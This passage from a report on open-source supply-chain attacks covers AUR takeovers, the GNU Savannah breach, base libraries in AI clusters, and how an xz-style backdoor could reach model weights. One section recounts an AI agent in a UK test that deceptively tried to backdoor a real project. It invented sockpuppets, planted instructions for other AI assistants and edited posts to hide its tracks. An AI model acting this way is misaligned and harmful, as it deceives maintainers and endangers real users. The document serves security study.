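Arch suspended new registrations, then reopened them on 13 July with small changes. These did not work, according to Fikar's *AUR opět s malware, zákaz adopce balíčků*. A second wave began on 29 July with the package openconnect-sso. The next day Robin Candau of the Arch team announced that the team had disabled package adoption while it dealt with the flood of malicious takeovers. The Russian news report *Arch Linux вновь атакуют через AUR, а проект покинул разработчик Foxboron* (2026) quotes the announcement.

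These attackers did not have to write useful patches or persuade a tired volunteer, but they gained much less than Jia Tan did. AUR entries are not part of the distribution's official packages, and Arch has long advised users to read the scripts before running them. Because hundreds of packages changed hands at once, the attackers could expect somebody to notice soon, so they targeted passwords, which they could use immediately.

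Distributions can make this route much harder without judging anyone's character, for example by holding back the first update after an adoption until a second person has read it. Debian has orphaned packages too, but a newcomer who wants to maintain one needs an established developer to upload the work.

In October 2026, attackers uploaded malware to the AUR without needing to take over an abandoned package. They gave their packages names resembling yay and paru, two popular tools for installing AUR software, to catch people who mistyped those names. *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the malware ran with root privileges.

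### Stolen accounts and servers

Someone who breaks into a maintainer's account immediately gains the trust that the maintainer built over years. In January 2026 the developers of Plone, a system for managing websites, dealt with force pushes that someone had made to their GitHub repositories. A force push replaces a branch's recorded history instead of adding to it. In *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes*, van Rees (2026) advised other projects to block force pushes on their main branches and to check their accounts for access tokens they did not recognise.

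An attacker who controls a code-hosting server can choose which maintainer to impersonate. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) runs one such server, GNU Savannah, with a few staff and volunteers. Savannah hosts hundreds of projects, including Bash, the command interpreter on most Linux systems, and Gnulib, the collection that the genuine build-to-host.m4 comes from.

On 30 October, two researchers at the security company Hacktron, rootxharsh and iamnoooob (2026), described in *Securing Internet-Critical Software* how they had taken control of Savannah that spring. Savannah accepted email addresses that contained commands, and one of its pages for managing encryption keys ran those commands on the server, so any registered user could exploit the flaw. The researchers found the database password in a configuration file, made their own account an administrator, and used an administrators' feature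 to act as Chet Ramey, who maintains Bash.

The site then showed them Ramey's list of login keys, where they could have added another and used it to change Bash's official repository under his name. They confirmed that the page accepted edits but did not add a key. An unpatched flaw in the server's kernel also gave them root access and a way into a GNU backup server.

rootxharsh and iamnoooob reported the problem on 11 May and kept looking, eventually finding 26 vulnerabilities, which the FSF fixed. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Patches Two-Year-Old Vulnerability Found by AI Researchers in GNU Savannah Repository*, the FSF said it had found no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the software on Savannah. The headline is probably wrong about the flaw's age, since rootxharsh and iamnoooob say the FSF traced the flaw to a release of 7 March 2026, about two months before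 their report.

Savannah's flaw would have let an attacker gain, in an afternoon, a position in any project on the site at least as good as the one Jia Tan worked for years to reach. That position would have been harder to keep, because Ramey might have noticed a change he had not made or a key that was not his, while the Jia Tan account had no honest owner to complain. Being able to push to the repository also would not have let the attacker sign a release with Ramey's private key.

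### The AI agent in the British test

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to earn a maintainer's trust by deception, though no person had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed this on 4 August in its *Incident Report*.

The institute was testing whether models could break into simulated computer networks (cyber ranges) and find protected data there. It tested seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had open access to the internet, and the institute had switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation.

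Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* summarises the technical report on the most serious run. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network and happened to find two real developers and a public project that had nothing to do with the test. The agent concluded that a computer inside the simulated network would automatically install the project's next release, so it set out to get malware into that release.

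The agent submitted a bug fix containing malicious code to the project. It researched the maintainers and invented several people. A bystander grew suspicious, ran the code in an isolated container and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas.

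The agent answered from a second account, posing as an independent user who had examined the change and found it safe. It also sent messages urging the maintainer to accept the change, and planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. After Demir's warning, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, so the malware never reached the project's users.

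The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) says the agent spent 34 hours trying to plant the backdoor. Gooding puts the whole run at 34.5 hours, including other work on the test, so the attack on the project itself probably took less time.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

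That figure doesn't measure how often the model would do this elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also influenced each other, because some agents left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. Gooding notes that in the two most serious runs, an error in the instructions had ruled out the intended way into the network. The institute also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It doubts that the error fully explains the behavior, since agents acted this way in some runs with correct instructions.

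In August, the institute could not say to what extent the agent had believed the real people were part of the exercise. In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the agent's own summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious change, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Even with sixteen such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it directly, with the same information, it usually replied that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

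Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the model kept finding bad arguments for the conclusion that let it finish its task. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself assessed the behaviour as severe.

The follow-up also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each starting after earlier attempts at a hacking task had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six did so in 8 per cent or less, and two of them never did. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which they were, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers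 could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that.

### Compared with Jia Tan

| | Jia Tan | The Mythos 5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time before submitting malicious code | Almost 28 months | Hours |
| Useful work | Hundreds of changes over more than two years | One bug fix, submitted with the malware |
| Rights in the project | Could merge changes and publish releases | None |
| Choice of target | A library that sshd loaded on major distributions | A project found through a coincidence of names |
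| Use of false identities | Complained about delays, later asked for updates | Vouched for the malicious change |
| Response to suspicion | A plausible technical explanation and a new version | Edited posts and presented the malware as an accident |
| Who stopped it | An engineer, after the release | A bystander and the maintainer, before the merge |

The difference in rights mattered most. Jia Tan needed nobody's approval by the time he planted anything, whereas the agent had to persuade a stranger to accept its first contribution while someone else was publicly explaining that it was malware. The agent's false witness was a new account that appeared at just the right moment, like Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, but this time a sceptical reader was already present.

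AI agents may be able to win maintainers' trust more skillfully than this one did. The agent was trying to solve a hacking test in a few days and had no reason to spend a year fixing translations. An operator who wanted to repeat Jia Tan's attack could tell an agent to do that. The agent also came up with false supporters without being told to deceive anyone, although it had probably learned about the xz attack in training, since people had written so much about it.

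Jia Tan presumably wanted access to other people's servers, while the agent was trying to get a flag in an exercise and would have exposed the project's real users to malware to do so. A maintainer who receives such a change can't tell which motive is behind it and has to refuse it either way. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

Human vigilance can't stop a malicious package if nobody has to approve it before it is published. In a separate test that Anthropic disclosed a few days before AISI's report, Mythos 5 published its own malicious package on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. According to Gooding, the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it.

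### The cost of many false contributors

Running the Jia Tan account probably cost at least $160,000 in labour, and AI models can now do nearly all of that work.

An agent that produced a similar record of about 450 commits, at an assumed $20 each in computing costs, would cost $9,000 to run. Having a person check on the account for an hour a week over 29 months would cost about $15,500 at the same rate of pay. One false contributor would therefore cost roughly $25,000, and a hundred would cost $2.5 million. These figures are guesses, but even if the true costs were several times higher, a national intelligence service could afford them.

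With so many accounts, the attacker no longer has to pick the right maintainer in advance. If each account had a 3 per cent chance of gaining release rights, and the chances were independent, ten accounts would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred would give 95 per cent. The attacker could also wait until an account gained release rights and write a backdoor only for that project, instead of writing a hundred in advance.

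In practice the chances would not be independent. Accounts run by the same system are likely to share habits, and a platform that identified one could search for the rest. The agents in the British test made this easier by leaving public messages for one another. More accounts also mean more people who might grow suspicious, and an operator can't shorten the months or years a cautious maintainer waits before sharing any rights.

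AI agents may already be making early, clumsy attempts to win maintainers' trust. A post on a personal blog, *an ai agent submitted code to fedora* (2026), describes an agent that closed Fedora bug reports with plausible but faulty comments and sent changes to several Linux projects where it had no history. One was lxqt-policykit, which gives desktop tools administrator rights. The agent referred to its changes in other projects, which made each change look more credible, and a second account submitted two of the changes. Whoever ran the agent may have meant no harm, since testing a new agent on public projects would leave much the same trail as building a false reputation.

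It is hard to predict how maintainers will respond to many more such contributions. They may become stricter with all newcomers, including honest ones. But a maintainer with hundreds of machine-written changes to read, even one who uses AI for review, may be more grateful than Collin was for a competent volunteer who offers to sort through them.

### The cases nobody has found

Most of the known attempts failed or came to light before they did much damage. This is only limited reassurance, because an attacker who took over a library, planted a backdoor and used it sparingly could go undetected.

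Suppose attackers have tried to take over 100 projects, and the public knows of nine failures and one success. If people notice 10 per cent of both failures and successes, then ten attempts succeeded. If they notice 18 per cent of failures but only 2 per cent of successes, then fifty succeeded. The public record is the same in both cases, so nobody can work out the success rate from it alone.

Many failed attempts also go unreported or undetected. A maintainer who ignores a pushy email seldom reports it to a foundation, and a fake contributor who gives up after a year looks like any other volunteer who lost interest. Some cases on the list, such as some of the emails to OpenJS, may not have been attacks.

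The time that attacks went unnoticed is misleading for the same reason, because an average would leave out every attack that is still running undetected. Freund exposed the xz backdoor after 34 days, and the code in flatmap-stream went unnoticed for about six weeks. In 2003 somebody broke into the GNU project's software distribution server. According to Help Net Security's *Statement Regarding GNU FTP Site Hack*, this apparently happened in March and the project discovered it only in the last week of July, though it did not believe that any source code had been altered.

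The AI Security Institute could look for missed cases more easily because it keeps transcripts of its tests. By August it had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The transcripts can show how often agents tried such things, but they help little in estimating how often maintainers would give in. The July incident's only evidence on that is one refusal, by a maintainer who had been warned.

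Open source projects have no comparable record of what their contributors were really doing, but auditors could examine a random sample of packages, including the tarballs and finished binaries. If they checked 300 and found no planted code, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 packages contained any. In a distribution with 30,000 packages, almost 300 could still contain planted code. The estimate also assumes that the auditors would recognise a backdoor, and Jones doubted that his own team at Fedora would.

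## How AI clusters inherit their Linux base libraries

The engineers who set up an AI cluster choose their version of PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, with some care. But their version of liblzma comes with the servers' operating system or with the base image of the containers their programs run in.

### The layers of an AI machine

The bottom layer is the host operating system, a Linux distribution with its kernel, package tool and hundreds of ordinary libraries. The service programs that start when the machine boots are systemd, sshd, monitoring tools and, in a cluster, a scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. The host also needs drivers for its network and its GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation.

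Model training and inference usually run inside a container. The container shares the host's kernel but has its own file system, which starts from a second Linux base image. NVIDIA's CUDA libraries for programming GPUs sit on top of that image, followed by PyTorch and then the laboratory's own code.

NVIDIA also sells complete AI servers under the name DGX. It describes the servers' operating system, DGX OS, as a custom Ubuntu distribution, and offers a variant for Red Hat Enterprise Linux. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026), version 8.0.0 came out on 31 August and combines Ubuntu 26.04 with drivers, monitoring tools, a kernel for NVIDIA's hardware, and Docker, a program for running containers. Administrators add CUDA afterwards.

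The machines that manage a cluster run much the same base software as the ones that do the calculating. NVIDIA's bill of materials for racks of its GB200 systems lists DGX OS 7.1, with Ubuntu 24.04.1, for the machines with GPUs, and Ubuntu 24.04.1 for the head nodes, which control the others.

Cloud providers have mostly chosen Ubuntu too. AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.12 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260718* (2026) describes Amazon's ready-made disk image for GPU servers. Amazon has another for GB200 and GB300 machines (AWS, 2026), and Alibaba Cloud offers a container for training and inference (running a finished model). Canonical (2025) recommends Ubuntu 24.04 for GB200 and GB300 racks. In February 2026, NVIDIA was still basing new versions of DGX OS 7 on that release.

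| System or image | Layer | Base system |
|---|---|---|
| DGX OS 8.0.0, August 2026 | Host | Ubuntu 26.04 |
| DGX OS 7.4.0, February 2026 | Host | Ubuntu 24.04.3 |
| AWS image with PyTorch, July 2026 | Host | Ubuntu 24.04.4 |
| AWS image for GB200 and GB300, March 2026 | Host | Ubuntu 24.04.4 |
| NVIDIA PyTorch container 26.02 | Container | Ubuntu 24.04 |
| Alibaba Cloud container 25.10 | Container | Ubuntu 24.04 |

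A large laboratory can build its own system image, so these release notes describe the usual starting point but not necessarily what a particular laboratory runs.

Ubuntu 24.04 would probably have included the backdoor if Freund had not found it. Most of the systems in the table would then have inherited it without anyone at NVIDIA, Amazon or Alibaba making a mistake. The GB200 and GB300 machines would not have been affected, because they use Arm processors and Jia Tan's script added the backdoor only to x86-64 builds. NVIDIA's H100, H200, B200 and B300 servers all use x86-64 processors.

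### Following liblzma through an AI image

It is much easier to find out which GPU driver one of these systems contains than which version of liblzma. A software bill of materials is supposed to itemise what a product contains, but NVIDIA's list for the GB200 racks and the component list for DGX OS 8.0.0 both show Ubuntu as a single entry.

Amazon's note for the July image is more detailed, but it lists only the 65 packages updated since the previous release. Judging by their names and version numbers, 38 are Python packages, 24 come from Ubuntu and three come from Docker and Amazon. The Ubuntu packages include the OpenSSH server, the archive tool tar and the download tool wget. They also include libraries for a photo format, Windows disks and the picture that appears while a computer starts up. None of these three libraries has an obvious use on a server for training models. liblzma is not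 on the list, presumably because its version had not changed.

An administrator can count the packages that dpkg, Ubuntu's package tool, has installed on a running machine with the command `dpkg -l | grep -c '^ii'`. NVIDIA published the results of this command for Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other devices. The complete software for one model had 2,204 packages. Older versions still had at least 969 after NVIDIA's engineers removed the desktop, the documentation and the development packages. A GPU server doesn't need a desktop, so its total is probably closer to the lower figure.

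Even a full count misses some software, because programs often contain compiled copies of other people's code that no package list records. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu, who runs a project to support maintainers, recalls finding this when he tried to list everything that companies depended on.

liblzma does appear in dpkg's list, under the name liblzma5. The people who prepare AI images don't have to ask for it, because dpkg itself needs it. It is therefore in Ubuntu's smallest container image too, and in everything built from that image. A server that runs containers from three different images can easily hold four copies of liblzma, and updating the host's copy leaves the other three as they were.

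A user has to go through several suppliers' documents to find out where a container's copy of a base library came from. NVIDIA's container for PyG, a PyTorch add-on for data about networks, is an example.

1. NVIDIA's *PyG Release 26.02* states that the container builds on the PyTorch container of the same version, which contains Ubuntu 24.04.
2. For the libraries that a PyTorch container takes from the CUDA container beneath it, NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* refers readers to the CUDA container's own notes.
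3. Ubuntu builds liblzma5 for version 24.04 from the source package xz-utils, version `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1build0.1`. The last part of that number marks a package that Ubuntu has rebuilt without changing the source.
4. Ubuntu took that source from Debian, whose security team had put together the reverted version.
5. Debian took the code from xz Utils 5.4.5.

Jia Tan, the attacker, made and released the tarball for xz 5.4.5, the version of the compression library that AI systems based on Ubuntu 24.04 run. Collin later checked it and found nothing malicious, so this is no reason for alarm. But users of these systems are relying on his check, and few of them are likely to know about it.

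Someone who followed the chain this far might still write to the wrong person, because Ubuntu names only Jonathan Nieder and Mohammed Adnène Trojette as the package's original maintainers for Ubuntu 24.04. Siewior, who had uploaded most of the recent versions, doesn't appear until Ubuntu's *Source Package* entry for the next release, 24.10.

The host's copy of liblzma matters more than those in containers, because logins to the server go through the host's sshd. Amazon's July image has OpenSSH 9.6, which predates the version that made libsystemd unnecessary. Whether this sshd still loads liblzma depends on whether Ubuntu has changed its patch since the attack. An administrator can check with `ldd /usr/sbin/sshd`, which lists the libraries that sshd loads. On Ubuntu 26.04, and therefore on DGX OS 8, systemd is recent enough that libsystemd no longer loads liblzma at startup.

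### How few people write these packages

Collin is again the only person who works on xz regularly. Ferreira (October 2026) reported in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* that nearly half of critical open source software relies on one or two people. The figure probably comes from sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet*, an analysis published about two weeks earlier that found this true of 11 of 23 projects. Heer (2026) pointed out in *The People Holding Up the Internet* that the analysis names no author. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) attributes it to the Reddit user Mastbubbles.

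The author picked 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers depend on and downloaded their change histories. Anyone who made at least ten changes between 7 October 2025 and 7 October 2026 counted as a regular contributor. The count left out automated accounts and merges, which only combine existing changes.

"Nearly half" is accurate for these 23 projects, but they are not a random sample, so the figure can't be extended to critical software in general. The figure also measures who writes changes, not who can approve or publish them. A maintainer who mostly reviews other people's work could write fewer than ten changes, and a finished library may need fewer than ten in a year.

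It is less certain that the maintainers are low-paid. Linux Stans lists eight of the projects, including xz, bash and the compression library zlib, as having no public grant, meaning it found no funding from the Sovereign Tech Agency, Alpha-Omega, Open Collective or GitHub Sponsors. Some of the maintainers may still be paid by an employer for this work.

The same count would have been misleading about xz in 2023. Jia Tan made 304 changes that year and Collin made 172, so the project would have looked healthier than before, with two busy contributors. Such counts show where a project is short of people, but not whether its newest helper is honest.

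Several other packages common on Linux servers depend on just as few people. One is libxml2, a library for reading XML data. Its only maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, stepped down as planned at the end of 2025, and Posch (2025) reported in *Libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* that the library briefly had no maintainer.

| Package | Use on a server | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| xz | Compresses and unpacks files | Lasse Collin wrote 97% of the changes in 2025 |
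| sudo | Lets chosen users run commands as root | Todd Miller made 5,408 of the 5,409 changes from 2008 to 2018 |
| Time zone database | Tells programs the local time | Paul Eggert made 218 of the past year's 251 changes, and Tim Parenti 28 |
| libxml2 | Reads XML files | Nick Wellnhofer alone, until late 2025 |

An attacker who already had a good record at libxml2 would not have needed sockpuppets to create a vacancy there. The time zone database has prepared for a vacancy more safely. In 2020 Eggert asked the project's mailing list to make Parenti his backup, in case he retired or became unavailable. Eggert chose his successor in public and under no pressure, which Collin had no chance to do.

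Larger surveys also find that a few people do most of the work, though each counts something different. Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026) reports that in 64 per cent of the projects in Census III, a study of the most widely used open source projects, four or fewer developers wrote 80 per cent of the commits. Open Source Security (2025) used data from ecosyste.ms, which tracks 11.8 million projects. About 7 million had a single maintainer, which is roughly 90 per cent of the projects left after excluding the 4 million whose number of maintainers was unknown. But many of the 11.8 million must be projects that hardly anyone uses.

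Having a single maintainer becomes a security risk when that person gets tired or ill, or wants to stop, and has to choose a helper or successor from among strangers. A careful maintainer who worked alone and turned down all help would have been safe from Jia Tan.

Open-source projects sometimes receive money after a scare. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and the Linux Foundation raised $5.4 million within two months, according to Linux Stans. OpenSSL had been operating on about $2,000 a year in donations. Miller said in February 2026 that he was looking for a sponsor for sudo, and after press coverage the project's budget on Open Collective reached about $61,700 a year. The sheets.works analysis ranks sudo above every other one-person project in its count, and it found no new money for xz after the backdoor.

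### Who checks the base system

Several organisations review these libraries, but "review" can mean three different things: a distribution's work on a package, a scan for known flaws, and a person or a model reading the code.

Companies that build on Ubuntu 24.04 rely on the distribution's checks of its packages. NVIDIA's *Release Guidance* refers DGX users to Ubuntu's security notices for flaws in those packages. This makes sense because the distribution knows its packages best, but an AI company may not notice a flaw that Ubuntu has missed.

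NVIDIA advises its customers to upgrade a few DGX systems first and check that their applications work before they upgrade the rest. This gives cluster administrators a small version of the delay that helped Debian, but most of them would be checking whether their training jobs still ran and might ignore a slow login.

In its July note, AWS says it scans all of its images for vulnerabilities according to Amazon's best practices, but it doesn't describe the method. Vulnerability scanners usually compare the name and version of each package with lists of known flaws. A scanner of this kind would have passed a server with xz 5.6.1 on 28 March 2024 and flagged it a day later, once CVE-2024-3094 was public. Such scanning is therefore very useful for cleaning up after a known backdoor, but it is almost useless for discovering a new one. A crude scanner could also raise a false alarm over Ubuntu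 24.04, because the version number of its clean xz package begins with 5.6.1.

Only the third kind of review might have found the backdoor before anyone installed it, and it is the least common. Some laboratories and cloud providers pay for it. SoftwareSeni's *Why the open source maintainer crisis became a boardroom emergency* describes Alpha-Omega, a programme of the Open Source Security Foundation. In 2025 the programme spent $5.8 million on 14 critical projects, completed more than 60 security audits and fixed 52 vulnerabilities. In March 2026 the foundation announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS and others.

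AI has made this kind of reading much easier. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, November 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft used AI to look for flaws in six open source projects. The AI produced thousands of raw findings, which the companies reduced to 99 checked reports, about 16 per project, and sent privately to the maintainers. The checking mattered because a maintainer like Collin could not have worked through thousands of unchecked findings.

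These efforts cover a few dozen projects at most, while a GPU server has perhaps a thousand packages. They also look mainly for programming errors in a project's source code, so they could miss a backdoor like the one in xz.

No AI laboratory seems to have published an account of reading the base packages on its clusters before installing them. Some may do so privately, since publishing the details could show attackers which packages they read. A customer can establish from public evidence that a distribution built the packages and that a cloud provider scanned the image, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone looked for planted code in liblzma.

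Starting so many AI systems from the same Ubuntu release has one advantage. If one organisation thoroughly examined the source, tarballs and finished files of the packages in Ubuntu 24.04, everyone who used that release would benefit. A few large companies could share the cost, as they already do for other audits.

### Old images that still contain the backdoor

A published container image keeps the same files until its owner deletes it, even if the distribution later releases fixes. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, showed that this had happened with xz.

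Binarly collected nearly 15 terabytes of images from Docker Hub, the largest public collection of container images, and used them to test a detector for ifunc misuse. In August 2025, more than 16 months after Freund's disclosure, it reported that 12 of Debian's images still contained the backdoor. Ten had labels with the date 11 March 2024, and two had no label.

Binarly then looked for images that other people had built on top of these. Docker Hub has no index of such images, and its nearly 12 million repositories were too many to search completely. The researchers listed likely repositories by hand and by searching Google for the fingerprints of the infected images. They found 24 more entries, two of which were the same image under different labels, bringing the total to just over 35.

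Some of the 24 images were personal projects. Others were more likely to end up in professional use, such as six versions of buildpack-deps (a collection of tools for compiling software) and an image for running automated jobs from GitHub. Eight contained OpenCV, a computer vision library. None came from NVIDIA or a large cloud provider.

The true number is certainly higher, because Binarly checked only Debian's images and those built directly on them. It also left out Fedora, openSUSE and the other affected distributions, since only Debian keeps its old images on Docker Hub.

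Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images, and Debian declined. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reports that Debian regards them as outdated "historical artifacts" that nobody should be using. According to Particle.news' *Docker Hub Retains 35 Container Images Harboring XZ-Utils Backdoor*, Debian also thought misuse unlikely, since an attacker would need a running sshd, network access to it and the matching private key.

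Binarly agreed that people should use current images and that the practical danger was limited, but argued that leaving a backdoor in public images, where an attacker might reach it over a network, was still a significant risk. Binarly sells software for finding such backdoors, so it benefits from the attention, but anyone can check the list of images it published.

Debian is right that the images pose little immediate danger, since containers seldom run sshd and only the attacker has the key. Its argument that users should avoid outdated images is weaker. For four of the 24 entries that Binarly found, the newest available version was infected, so a user who followed Debian's advice would still have received the backdoor.

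Deleting Debian's 12 images would have stopped people from building new images on them, but it would not have fixed the ones already built, because each of those includes Debian's files. Only the owners of those images can fix them, by rebuilding from a clean base, and nobody can identify all the owners without an index.

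## What an xz-style backdoor would give an attacker at an AI laboratory

Suppose Freund had ignored his slow logins, and an AI laboratory had installed a new GPU cluster in November 2024. The attacker could have run commands on a machine in that cluster if four conditions held: the machine's Linux release contained a backdoored version of xz, it had an x86-64 processor, its sshd loaded liblzma, and he could connect to that sshd. Many ordinary clusters would not have met all four conditions. Where they were met, he would have controlled a machine, but he might still have had much more to do to reach the model weights.

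### The four conditions

| Condition | Common set-ups that meet it | Common set-ups that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Release with a bad xz | Ubuntu 24.04 | Ubuntu 22.04, Debian 12, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 |
| x86-64 processor | Servers with H100 or H200 GPUs | GB200 machines, which use Arm |
| sshd that loads liblzma | Ubuntu's standard sshd | An sshd compiled without the systemd patch; most containers, which run no sshd |
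| SSH port within reach | A cloud server with a public address and an open SSH port | Machines behind a VPN or on an isolated network |

The release is the hardest condition to judge, because nobody seems to have published figures on how many AI clusters had adopted Ubuntu 24.04 by then, seven months after it came out. Operators of expensive machines often wait until GPU drivers and training software support a new release. But NVIDIA and Amazon later based their own GPU systems on 24.04, so a laboratory that waited might only have delayed the infection until it next reinstalled its machines.

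Arm processors would have protected the GPU machines but not necessarily the whole cluster. The login servers, storage servers and machines that schedule jobs may well be x86-64 even when the GPU machines are not. Administrators use some of these machines to control the rest of the cluster.

Most containers would have carried the bad library without any effect. But some programs that spread a training job over several machines start their processes through SSH, and engineers may run sshd inside the containers for them. Even there, the backdoor would not always have worked. Freund thought it could probably run only on systems with glibc, the C library that most distributions use. Alpine, a popular base for small containers, uses a different C library.

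The last condition depends on the laboratory's network more than on Linux. GPU machines usually have private addresses, and staff reach them through a VPN or a login server, so a stranger on the internet can't connect to them directly. But if the login server itself faces the internet and meets the other three conditions, the attacker can take control of it, and the private addresses no longer stop him from reaching the GPU machines. He would still need a separately signed message for each GPU machine.

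### From one machine to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal weights, drawn partly from interviews with 32 experts. RAND counted an attack as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count.

The backdoor's value to an attacker depends on where it runs. An attacker with root access to a login server could watch staff connect but would probably find no model weights there. Root access to a machine running the model would put him where the weights are held in memory. Several barriers can stand between the two machines.

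A laboratory can limit the use of such a backdoor by putting the machines that hold weights on a network that accepts connections from only a few others, or from nothing outside the building. The xz backdoor waited for someone to connect, so nobody outside a fully isolated network could have sent it a command. But isolation is hard to maintain. Many secret government networks run automatic tests for accidental links to the internet, and one expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

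Root on an infected machine overrides that machine's own permissions, but a separate storage server can still refuse its requests. RAND recommends that researchers use model weights only through software that runs the model without releasing the files, and that several people approve any full copy. The storage server's access limits may also fail if it has the same backdoor and the attacker can reach it.

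Encryption protects stored weights as long as the keys are kept elsewhere. But a machine that runs the model has to decrypt the weights, and anyone with root access can normally read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the decrypted data in a protected part of the hardware that root on the host can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

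*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in current chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected area of the CPU to isolate memory, whereas the paper favors having the GPU control that isolation independently. In common designs, the protected area holds a whole virtual machine with its own Linux system, which may include its own copy of liblzma. A backdoor in that copy would already be inside the protected area, but it would still need an sshd there, which a careful designer would leave out.

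### How long the weights would take to leave

Model weights are very large, which gives defenders an advantage they don't have with passwords or documents. In 2024, RAND put the weights of some frontier models at a terabyte or more. A laboratory can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, enough that a thief would need years to copy a model.

RAND gives several possible limits. The times below are for one terabyte and for a tenth of that, because a thief may not need the whole model. RAND notes that a copy compressed to four bits per weight can still perform well, and advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full model.

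| Outgoing data | One terabyte | A tenth of a terabyte |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncapped line at 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 5 per cent of the full weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The limit has to cover all outgoing data together. RAND also suggests that a laboratory could give each approved researcher a quota of a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year. RAND's suggested overall limit for the same arrangement is 1 per cent of the weights a year, which is one-sixtieth of that amount.

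An attacker with root can switch off a data-transfer limit enforced by software on the infected machine, but can't speed up a cable or separate device that physically carries only so much data. RAND therefore recommends that hardware enforce the limit at the fourth of its five security levels, which covers attacks by capable state agencies. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend a physical limit, because it works even if nobody notices the theft.

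Monitoring may reveal a theft before it finishes. The backdoor could alter sshd's log on the infected machine, but not records of network traffic kept by a separate device. RAND also recommends regularly comparing the software on each machine with a trusted reference copy, known as a gold image. This would catch later tampering with a machine but not the xz backdoor, because the reference copy would contain the same infected package.

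RAND suggests sending the logs over a link that physically carries data in one direction only, from the monitored machines to a separate network. This would be a good defence even if the log server had the backdoor too, since sshd can't complete a login without sending data back.

### What the security standards ask of base software

RAND names operating systems among the products through which an attacker could reach a laboratory, and mentions the xz attack as an example of malicious code in outside components. But it calls xz a "common Linux SSH utility", when xz is compression software. The error matters a little, because someone who checked all the SSH software on a server could easily have missed a compression library.

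RAND's five security levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Several of the measures concern third-party software.

| Level | Measure | Likely effect on a backdoored liblzma |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it | None, since xz was old and widely trusted |
| 3 | Require suppliers whose code could reach sensitive material to match the laboratory's own security | Would exclude xz, along with much of Ubuntu |
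| 4 | Run only applications that have passed a thorough security review | Might find it, if the reviewers also examined shared libraries |
| 4 | Require SLSA level 3 build records | Little, since Jia Tan was a genuine maintainer |
| 5 | Use only software written internally or by an extremely reliable source | Would exclude xz, unless the laboratory maintained its own copy |

A laboratory could not apply the level 3 rule literally and still use an ordinary Linux distribution, because a volunteer who writes a compression library at home cannot match the security of a company with a large security team. The laboratory would have to do the checking itself or remove the library.

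RAND acknowledges that the level 4 measures have limits. It warns that SLSA does not rule out malicious code the supplier added on purpose, and that a program can meet the standard while relying on others that don't. It also expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. The base system underneath them has the same problem.

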